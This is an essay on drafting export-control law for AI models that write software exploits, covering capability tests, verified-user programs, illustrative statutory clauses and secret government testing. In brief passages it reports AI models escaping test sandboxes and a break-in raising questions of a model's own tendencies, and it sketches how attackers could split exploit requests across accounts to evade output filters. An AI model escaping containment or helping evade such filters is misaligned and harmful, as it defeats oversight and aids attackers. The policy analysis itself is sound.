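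The evidence that hacking skill follows coding skill is good but incomplete. According to Epoch AI, skeptics point out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold as a general model, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But hacking skill can lag behind coding skill for a time. Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding and fixing flaws, but when Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. A rule aimed at exploit-writing could therefore have covered Mythos Preview alone, while a rule aimed at finding flaws might have covered both models.

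The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Sol, a general model, and the version of it that OpenAI fine-tuned. The extra training helped on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, Sol still did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Most of the skill seems to have been in Sol already.

That summer, a "specially designed" test would have restricted one OpenAI model while exempting another that was more capable of cyberattacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build chains of exploits, so the phrase fits it well, but in August the company rated it below its Critical threshold. Three weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra, a general model that the test would have exempted, as Critical.

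Specialized training can still improve performance. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in November, outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). A design-purpose rule would cover GPT-6 Cyber, but it would also give the next developer a reason to mix the same training into its general model and sell only that model.

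### When an exploit is a proof and when it is a crime

When the system that Carlini and colleagues describe succeeds, it produces a bug report, instructions for reproducing the problem and an exploit that proves the flaw to the program's maintainers.

American law mostly separates a defender's exploit from a criminal's by permission, since the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break into computers without authorization. A tester can do her job by running an exploit on her own copy of a program, but she commits a crime if she runs it against a hospital that never hired her. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* draws a similar line. The company examines open-source software freely but closed-source software only with appropriate authorization.

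An example in OpenAI's August announcement shows how little one can tell about a program's use from its code. The company asked four versions of its models for a program that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Thieves value cookies because they can keep a person logged in to a website. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, which OpenAI presented as an improvement. It is one for a tester working on a client's laptop, but the same program would open the owner's accounts if someone ran it on a stolen laptop.

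The Wassenaar drafters faced the same difficulty and eventually exempted certain exchanges between researchers. AI adds to the difficulty because one defensive project can now produce many exploits. According to Johnson, OpenAI developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The company reported the flaws to those responsible for the code, who patched them. The same exploits would have been extremely dangerous in a criminal's hands.

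### Drawing the line by user

AI companies have responded by checking who their customers are. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April set out to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI's stated reason was that "risk isn't defined by the model alone."

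Since August, OpenAI has offered two levels of access, both under the name Daybreak. Blue gives approved defenders the general models with fewer filters, and Red gives them the models trained for security work. Applicants prove their identity, sign legal statements about how they will use the models and accept monitoring. Individuals have also needed a hardware security key since September. When it started the program, OpenAI said it would still prohibit approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, or doing destructive or unauthorized testing.

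OpenAI also tries to make sure it can see what vetted customers do. It may limit access for customers who want it to keep no records or who use its models through another company's platform. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a further precaution of training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This addresses the risk that an authorized test spreads to a system outside the agreement, but it relies on the customer to describe the agreement honestly.

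Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with selected organizations and included about 150 by June. Later in June, the Commerce Department made a similar distinction between users when it exempted trusted partners from the Mythos 5 license requirement, citing "appropriate safeguards", according to Tech Policy Press.

A user's identity is easier to prove in court than a model's ability. A prosecutor can show that a company gave a restricted model to someone it had not checked, without anyone having to run a benchmark. But identity is a weaker guide to what a person will do next. Peter Williams, the defense contractor's manager who sold exploit components to a Russian broker, would presumably have passed any of these checks. Private companies also currently decide whether an independent researcher in Nairobi, for example, counts as a defender. If a statute relied on such approvals, fairness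 would require published criteria and a way to appeal.

### What the defenders found

If a control keeps these models from defenders, they will find and fix fewer flaws, and the counts so far give some idea of how many. By June, Glasswing's members had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. By April, OpenAI's automated service, Codex Security, had helped fix over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Johnson reports that GPT-6 Cyber's early work also found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox, which have since been patched.

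Anthropic (2026) publishes the fullest record, which covers its own searches of open-source software up to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

More than half of the reported flaws went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may not be real. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight. The security company VulnCheck is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals details only after a waiting period. It also reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's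 newer scanning service and rated six others as low severity.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That is weak evidence, because the project was meant to tell maintainers about flaws before attackers found them. The slow pace of patching is a better criticism, and it matters for the law. About 4,450 reported flaws had no known patch in early November. Any working exploit attached to one of those reports would probably still be usable, so a leak from a defender's files could do as much harm as an attacker's own search.

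### Controlled information in an answer

In 2025, Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argued that American officials were wrong to concentrate on chips and model weights, because a foreign adversary may not need either. If an online model explains how to build part of a radar, the adversary receives controlled information while the weights stay on a server in the United States.

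The argument relies on how export law defines the information it controls. The rules on arms cover "technical data" and the rules on dual-use goods cover "technology", and both definitions depend on what the information is for. A blueprint for a missile part therefore needs an export license whether an engineer or a model produced it.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether this could happen in practice. It worked with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, and asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the result is a proof of concept. The test also concerned weapons hardware rather than exploits. Oddly, under the American list, a finished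 exploit usually needs no license, but an explanation of how to develop one might.

According to Just Security, the company that runs the model is the likely exporter. Dual-use rules define the exporter as the person with authority "to determine and control" what leaves the country, and the company chooses the model's users and filters. Because civil liability does not depend on fault, a company could be fined even if a user tricked its model into answering.

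The usual exemption for published information would not always cover a model's output. A model may combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication.

A company can't easily comply with such a rule. An expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality, which users can hide. Refusing every question near a controlled subject would make the model far less useful to students and engineers. Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive fields, accept that no filter is perfect and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. For AI companies' own staff, it suggests the control plans that universities and defense firms already use, which include logs, screening and audits.

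This is sound advice for a short list of weapons secrets. It has a further weakness as a way to control exploit-writing, because a user can divide the work into steps. Just Security notes that filters struggle with dangerous requests inside an innocent context, such as help with code. Anthropic's own search for flaws uses steps that a maintainer might request on a normal workday. The system first asks a model to rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain bugs. Other copies of the model then examine one file each, and a final copy is given a report and asked whether the bug is real and interesting.

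An attacker could send such steps from different accounts, or to different companies' models, and then combine the results. No single answer would contain an exploit and no company would see all the steps, so a rule about outputs would probably miss the attack. A company that keeps records can sometimes notice the pattern across one customer's requests, which is a good reason to require monitoring for sensitive access. The person who combines the results remains liable for the attack, but the police may not be able to find him.

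### Capability, tendency and availability

A statement that a model "can" do something may refer to its capability, its tendency or its availability. Capability is what the model can do when testers remove the safeguards and try hard to get a result. Tendency is what it does without being told to, such as attacking a system. Availability is what a particular user can get from it.

When AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April, it was careful to specify that the model could carry out attacks in several stages when testers had "explicitly directed" it to and given it network access. That finding concerns capability, while the Hugging Face break-in raised a question of tendency. Capability and tendency can move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's newest Mythos model is better at finding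 flaws and less inclined to escape from a test environment.

What a model can do and what it will do for users differ just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2% of advanced requests from vetted users, yet it beat the specialized model on ExploitBench, probably because a benchmark looks like an exercise rather than an attack on a live system. An inspector who measured only how often Sol completed users' requests would have concluded that it was nearly harmless.

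A statute should use capability to decide which models it covers, because weights can leak, filters can fail, and a model that never attacks anyone on its own initiative will still be useful to a criminal who directs it. How a model tends to behave is a poor basis for an export list, but it matters for rules on how developers contain and supervise their models.

A capability test would soon cover nearly every leading general model, including products with excellent safeguards. This is the main objection to such a test, and it would be a serious fault if every covered model needed a license for every use. The law can avoid this by basing the developer's duties on how the model is made available. Sending the weights abroad could require a license, while a well-protected service stays open to the public and verified defenders get more access. Under such a law, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would both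 have been covered in June 2026, but a customer in Toronto could still have asked Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet.

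## How could an enforceable definition of exploit generation be drafted?

An enforceable rule on exploit generation would probably need two stages. Developers would use an inexpensive public screen to find out whether to ask for a ruling, and a fuller test would then determine whether their model needs an export license. Shorter definitions cover ordinary tools, miss some dangerous systems, or leave owners unsure whether their systems are covered.

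### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations. No legislature has considered them, and the numbers are examples.

> **Illustration 1: plain words**
>
> No person may export, without a license, software that is capable of generating an exploit.

This clause covers far too much. A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run, so it generates an exploit whenever somebody gives it an exploit's source code. Limiting the clause to "specially designed" software would exempt compilers, but it would probably exempt general AI models too.

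> **Illustration 2: fixed score**
>
> No person may export, without a license, the weights of an AI model that writes working exploits for at least 50 of the 100 vulnerabilities in Annex A. Testers must remove the model's filters and refusals, use the software in Annex B, and allow ten attempts per vulnerability and 50 million tokens per attempt.

> **Illustration 3: screen and ruling**
>
> 1. *Screen.* This section applies to any AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It also applies to a smaller model, or a system built around one, that solves at least 10 of the 50 tasks in the public screening test or that the Testing Office names in a published notice.
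> 2. *Duty to screen.* Anyone who offers an AI model or system for security work must run the screening test before exporting it.
> 3. *Ruling.* The maker of a model or system under paragraph 1 must obtain a ruling before exporting it. Publishing it or giving foreign customers online access counts as exporting it. The ruling lasts until further training raises the screening score by five tasks.
> 4. *Evaluation.* The Office tests the model or system on 400 unpublished vulnerabilities, with safeguards off and the best available scaffold, within published limits on tokens and attempts.
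> 5. *Margin.* A model or system needs a license if it exploits 217 or more of the vulnerabilities, and needs none if it exploits 183 or fewer. One in between needs no license for six months, after which the Office tests it again.
> 6. *Exclusions.* No license is needed for programs without an AI model, for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or for an online service that takes reasonable steps to give exploits only to verified defenders.
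> 7. *Deadline and appeal.* The Office must rule within 30 days, with written reasons, and may extend that period once by 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the maker may proceed. An independent panel hears appeals.
> 8. *Expiry.* The tests, limits and scores expire after one year unless the Secretary renews or replaces them by published rule.
> 9. *Knowledge.* Despite the other paragraphs, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the recipient will use the item to enter computers without authorization.

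The cutoffs in paragraph 5 allow for random variation. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would have a slightly less than 5% chance of scoring 217 or more, and the same chance of scoring 183 or fewer.

### Five products under each clause

Suppose a frontier coding model exploits 70% of the test flaws once testers remove its safeguards. A small open model, trained with 10^24 operations, exploits 15% of them with the official test software. A security company builds a scaffold that raises the small model's rate to 60%.

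| Product | Plain words | Fixed score | Screen and ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which finds bugs by feeding a program random input | Arguably covered, because an input that crashes a server may count as an exploit. The owner couldn't know. | Not covered. The owner could know. | Not covered if it contains no AI model. The owner could know. |
| Penetration-testing framework | Covered. The owner could know. | Not covered. The owner could know. | Not covered, except for a sale to a known attacker. The owner could know. |
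| Frontier coding model with safeguards | Disputed, because the model can write exploits but usually refuses. The owner couldn't know. | Weights covered, online service not. The owner could know after testing. | Weights need a license, online service doesn't. The owner would know before training that it needed a ruling. |
| The same weights without safeguards | Covered. The owner could know. | Weights covered, online service not. The owner could know after testing. | Both need a license. The owner would know before training that it needed a ruling. |
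| Small open model in a strong scaffold | Covered, but perhaps only the scaffold's builder is responsible. The model's maker couldn't know. | Not covered, because the official software gets only 15%. The owner could know. | The assembled system needs a license, the model alone doesn't. The builder would know after the screening test that it needed a ruling. |

The fixed-score clause gives owners good notice but lets two dangerous products through. A developer could keep its model's weights in the country and sell foreigners unfiltered access to the model. The security company could export a system that exploits 60% of the flaws, because Annex B requires testers to use a weaker scaffold.

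The screen-and-ruling clause covers both, but a criminal who builds a scaffold in private won't ask for a ruling. A small general model that nobody offers for security work also escapes until the Office notices it, which may be after its weights are public. The clause also requires some developers to get a ruling before publishing weights, which invites a free-speech challenge.

Some newer fuzzers use a language model to write test code, so they would lose the exclusion for programs without AI. They would still usually score low enough to pass the screening test if its tasks require working exploits instead of crashes.

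### How much should the statute settle in advance?

Legal rules, such as speed limits, settle in advance what counts as a breach, while standards, such as a duty to drive safely, leave much of that decision to whoever applies them. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same question comes up often.

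Kaplow's argument applies differently to frontier models and to security testing tools. Only a few companies train models near the frontier, so an expert office can judge each model individually. Thousands of firms sell fuzzers, scanners and testing tools, and they need a rule they can apply in an afternoon. The screen-and-ruling clause therefore uses simple rules to release most products and reserves expensive individual review for the few that remain.

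Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) distinguishes between how clear a rule's words are, how easily people can apply it, and how well it fits its purpose. The fixed-score clause is clear and easy to apply, but it fits its purpose poorly because it exempts the small model in its strong scaffold.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, supervise companies closely, and add specific rules as they learn more. Their reasons include that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and regulators have little expertise. They also assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, and say that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

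Some of those assumptions are now weaker for exploit writing. British and American institutes have tested many models, and a small security company facing a criminal export law can't cope with uncertainty as easily as OpenAI can. But safeguards still change within weeks, so the advice suits the exclusion for online services. A drafter who replaced the "reasonable steps" standard with a requirement to use today's best filter would have to amend the clause after the next jailbreak.

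### Why the cheap screen comes first

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend compute as an initial filter, partly because outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. They argue that capability tests should then be used to decide which precautions a model needs.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adds a third type of threshold, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. A regulator might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. American aviation guidance already sets a numerical limit of this kind, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

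Koessler and colleagues don't think AI risk estimates are reliable enough to decide individual cases, but they would use them to help set the capability threshold. The 50% threshold in the illustrations is arbitrary. Officials could defend a threshold better if they first said how much extra damage they wanted to prevent. They might find that a model with a 20% success rate is already dangerous because an attacker can choose among thousands of targets.

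A compute threshold alone would miss the small model in its scaffold. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, a range that extends to both sides of the clause's threshold. They also advised regulators to leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because it usually added only about 1%. That advice is much weaker now because companies put far more of their effort into the later stages of training.

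Computation during use can also raise a model above the capability level the threshold was meant to capture, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute thresholds it surveys imposes a duty based on computation during use, but it still considers training compute a useful first screen.

The public screening test fills part of this gap because its score reflects the scaffold and the computing power spent on each task. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for audits, in which a system could qualify through its general ability or through a separate threshold for a particular risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises legislators to match the threshold to their aim, and mentions tests on finding software vulnerabilities as a way to identify models that might enable cyberattacks.

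The screening test can be crude because a high score leads only to an examination. If a model scores high because it has memorized the answers, its developer loses a few weeks to an unnecessary examination. A developer who trains a large model to fail the screening test gains nothing, since the compute threshold still applies.

### Can a statute point to somebody else's test?

Legislators often avoid drafting technical rules by making an outside document part of the law, which is called incorporation by reference. Building codes and electrical standards frequently become binding this way. A drafter could replace Annex A with a published benchmark such as ExploitBench.

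Under US federal rules, an agency that incorporates a document adopts one edition, and later revisions don't apply automatically. This stops a private body from changing the law by revising its document. If a definition incorporated ExploitBench, the same rule would leave regulators with an old edition after models had mastered it.

The incorporated document must also be reasonably available to the people it affects, so an agency can't incorporate a secret set of tasks. It can incorporate a public protocol that describes the kinds of flaws, the defenses left on, the budget, the scaffold and the grading. The screen-and-ruling clause relies on this division between public protocol and secret tasks. Developers would know what the test covers and the threshold score, but not the specific tasks.

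Europe applies outside standards less strictly. A company that follows an official harmonized standard for a product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, but it may show compliance in another way. A similar rule for AI could let a developer use its own scaffold if it produced a higher score than the official one.

### Presumptions, safe harbors and advance rulings

A rebuttable presumption treats something as true until someone proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act uses one for large models, and it works well for deciding who must notify a regulator, but it is much riskier in an American criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that could have led jurors to presume the defendant's intent instead of requiring the state to prove it. So a prosecutor couldn't rely on a presumption that every model trained with more than 10^25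 operations writes exploits.

The screen-and-ruling clause avoids this problem by penalizing the failure to get a ruling. Prosecutors would use records to prove that the model crossed the screen and that the company exported it without a ruling. For a willful violation, they would also have to prove what the company knew, but jurors would not have to assess the model's hacking skill. A laboratory can similarly be punished for keeping an unregistered select agent. The penalty should be small if the model later turns out to be harmless.

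A safe harbor protects people who take a specified precaution. Under this clause, a company should face no penalty for exporting its small model if it ran the screening test honestly and the model solved fewer than ten tasks. The company would lose that protection if it had trained the model to fail or later learned that the score was wrong.

The protection should apply only to the licensing duty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), assessing a proposal for mandatory government tests before release, treats liability for severe harm "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the other duties. If passing a test gave a developer complete immunity, the developer would have little reason to fix a danger the test missed.

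An advance ruling tells a company how the law applies before the company acts. Developers may already ask for one under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) of June 2, 2026, but the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. A statute could make advance rulings binding on officials, which the rulings on bump stocks were not.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes that each review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The government would have to explain its choice in writing. This would have helped Anthropic in its June negotiations.

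### Temporary listings and controls based on knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the 0Y521 series, the temporary category that Mayer Brown suggested for AI models. The series covers unlisted items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the government wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Departments of Defense and State must agree to each listing. A listing takes effect only after publication, and then normally requires a license for exports to every country except Canada.

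A listing expires after a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security may extend it for two more years if the government has proposed the control to its international partners, and the Under Secretary may extend it further in the national interest. The official table shows the date each item will return to EAR99, the category that rarely needs a license. According to the Bureau, an item's description may be a model number or something broader. One entry named a single product, an epoxy called XBS that hides components from X-rays.

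The Commerce Department could have used this table in June 2026 to name Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or to describe what worried it about them. Either would have given competitors more information than a private letter, and the expiry date would have forced officials to revisit the decision.

The series has faults that a new statute shouldn't copy. Companies can't appeal a listing through the Bureau's ordinary process. Some commenters on the proposal feared that it would be "vague and worrisome," like the munitions category it resembled. Others thought three years was too long, and the Bureau replied that international negotiations take time.

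The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) records that software for analyzing satellite images, listed in January 2020, stayed in the 0Y521 series for the full three years. Three years is a very long time for an AI test to remain useful, since a model got a perfect score on ExploitBench within months of its release.

A catch-all control covers unlisted items when the exporter knows about a dangerous buyer or use. Paragraph 9, for example, would apply to the penetration-testing framework if a salesperson learned that the customer planned to attack a hospital, even though no other paragraph covers that product.

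Catch-all controls are useful as a backstop but would make a poor main definition. A company that publishes weights doesn't know who will download them, and an online service may know only a user's email address. Officials can also interpret such a control very broadly, as they did with the military-intelligence rule behind the June letter.

Ordinary criminal law is a better tool against attackers who never export anything. The June executive order told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors in those cases have to prove the intrusion, and the model's test score doesn't matter.

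### Who holds the secret test, and who pays?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to letting the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both set the June order's threshold and decide which models cross it, because no technically skilled outsider can catch the agency's errors. It proposes giving the assessments to federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

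This is a sensible division of work. Another reason the NSA is an awkward custodian is that it uses software flaws for intelligence and might prefer to keep a good one secret. Whenever a model finds a new flaw, a testing office should have to report it to the people who can fix it.

The 400 unpublished vulnerabilities would attract thieves. A safer source would be flaws that programmers have already fixed but haven't yet publicly described. The clearinghouse that the June order also created, led by the Treasury Department to validate vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, could supply such flaws every month. The Office would have to run the tests on its own machines, because a developer that hosts the test could record the questions. Developers would therefore have to trust the Office with their weights. That is a lot to ask, and it is a good argument for using a small number of very secure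 laboratories.

Private assessors could do this work instead of a government office. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a private market would have to start from scratch, and that a government office could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier laboratories. Private firms might be more useful for the cheap screening test, which many more companies would have to run.

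At Mythos Preview's average cost of $204 per run on ExploitBench, ten attempts at each of 400 tasks would cost about $816,000. The government could charge large developers a flat fee, whatever the result, and pay for tests of models from universities and small firms itself. The Office's budget shouldn't depend on pleasing developers. American drug companies have helped pay for the government's reviews of their products since 1992, and critics have long worried that this makes reviewers too friendly to the companies.

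De Mooy wants developers to be free to release a model once the evaluation deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a deadline makes the test's strength depend on the evaluator's capacity, because a developer can release its model if the evaluator is late. A government could therefore weaken the rule by underfunding the Office.

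Thirty days is realistic for a limited test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American testers published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights. But the overall score depended on only 41 tasks. More than 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so the Office would need to clear older and plainly weaker models by reviewing their records.

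Appeals are difficult when the evidence is secret. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an AI agency must apply its criteria consistently and have a reasonable basis for finding that a model failed. A developer should at least see its model's score, the number of tasks in each group and a description of any disputed successes. An expert with a security clearance could examine the logs on the developer's behalf and look for broken graders. The appeal panel should be able to order a new test on different tasks, since this may take less time than arguing about the old result.

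### Does a secret test hide the real rule?

A statute that leaves the decision to a testing office may look public even though the part that matters is secret. Recent experience supports this objection. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework for the June order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fear that officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start in AI.

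Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

De Mooy answers the objection by separating the threshold from the test. In export control, officials have long published limits such as key lengths while keeping their assessment methods classified. Under an AI rule, regulators could publish the screen, the kinds of ability that matter, the standard of evidence, and yearly figures on reviews and outcomes. Only the tasks and specific technical findings would need to stay secret.

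The analogy with key length isn't perfect, because an exporter can measure a key exactly as an official does but can't run a secret test in advance. That difference is tolerable if the consequences begin only after a ruling. A developer that knows it needs a ruling, gets one within 30 days and may rely on it has fair notice, even if it never sees the test questions.

Congress also has to give the Office explicit power to set the tests and scores, which would leave defendants much less to dispute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a dispute over the phrase "small electric motors." The Energy Department said it included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers objected that motors of 1 horsepower or more weren't small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a judge would now be more likely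 to choose the better reading independently. If Congress wrote only "capable of generating an exploit," a defendant could similarly argue that whatever score the Office chose didn't fit the phrase.

### How can the number stay current?

Critics of numerical thresholds can point to American export controls on supercomputers, which in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became so fast that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measurement became useless, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best."

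Officials therefore need the power to change both the test and the pass mark. California's SB 1047 would have let an agency change the bill's compute threshold but not switch to a different measure. Under a similar law on exploit generation, the agency could have raised the pass mark on ExploitBench to 100%, but ordinary models would soon have reached that score too.

American rulemaking normally takes several months to several years, because agencies must publish a proposal, consider comments and often wait for White House review. Export controls are less affected because Congress has exempted them from most of those steps, but the exemption also removes public criticism that might expose a bad test. A reasonable compromise would let the Office change the tasks at any time, change the scores once a year after a short comment period, and issue emergency rules that take effect immediately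 and last 90 days.

The drafters must also decide what happens if officials do nothing. Under the 0Y521 series, the control lapses. SB 1047 would have kept its original threshold in force until the agency acted. A lapse protects companies from an outdated rule but could free a dangerous model from control because officials missed a deadline. For exploit-writing, it may be best to let the scores expire but keep the duty to notify the Office, so that officials at least know which models are leaving the country.

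### Keeping allied countries to one reading

A company that exports from several countries needs them to classify its model in the same way, which is already hard because legal definitions vary. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts these definitions by whether they depend on a written description, a numerical threshold, the context of use, an official designation or the type of output. Two allies could adopt different methods and classify the same model weights differently, even if each applied its own law correctly.

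The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to write a capability-based definition and update it on a regular schedule. This would help other countries only if CAISI also shared the test, because their officials can't apply a threshold that exists only on a classified American computer.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that two or three governments could start by agreeing on a protocol, sharing the secret tasks and accepting one another's rulings. They could also publish short explanations of decided cases, including difficult ones such as the fuzzer that contains a language model. Customs officials have a comparable system for tariffs, in which an international committee issues opinions on how to classify particular goods. The Wassenaar members had no such body for intrusion software, which is partly why British and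 American officials interpreted the same words so differently.

Allies will also want something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June without warning or any contractual remedy. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access. A country with such a guarantee would have more reason to enforce the shared definition and less reason to build its defenses on open models that no license covers.
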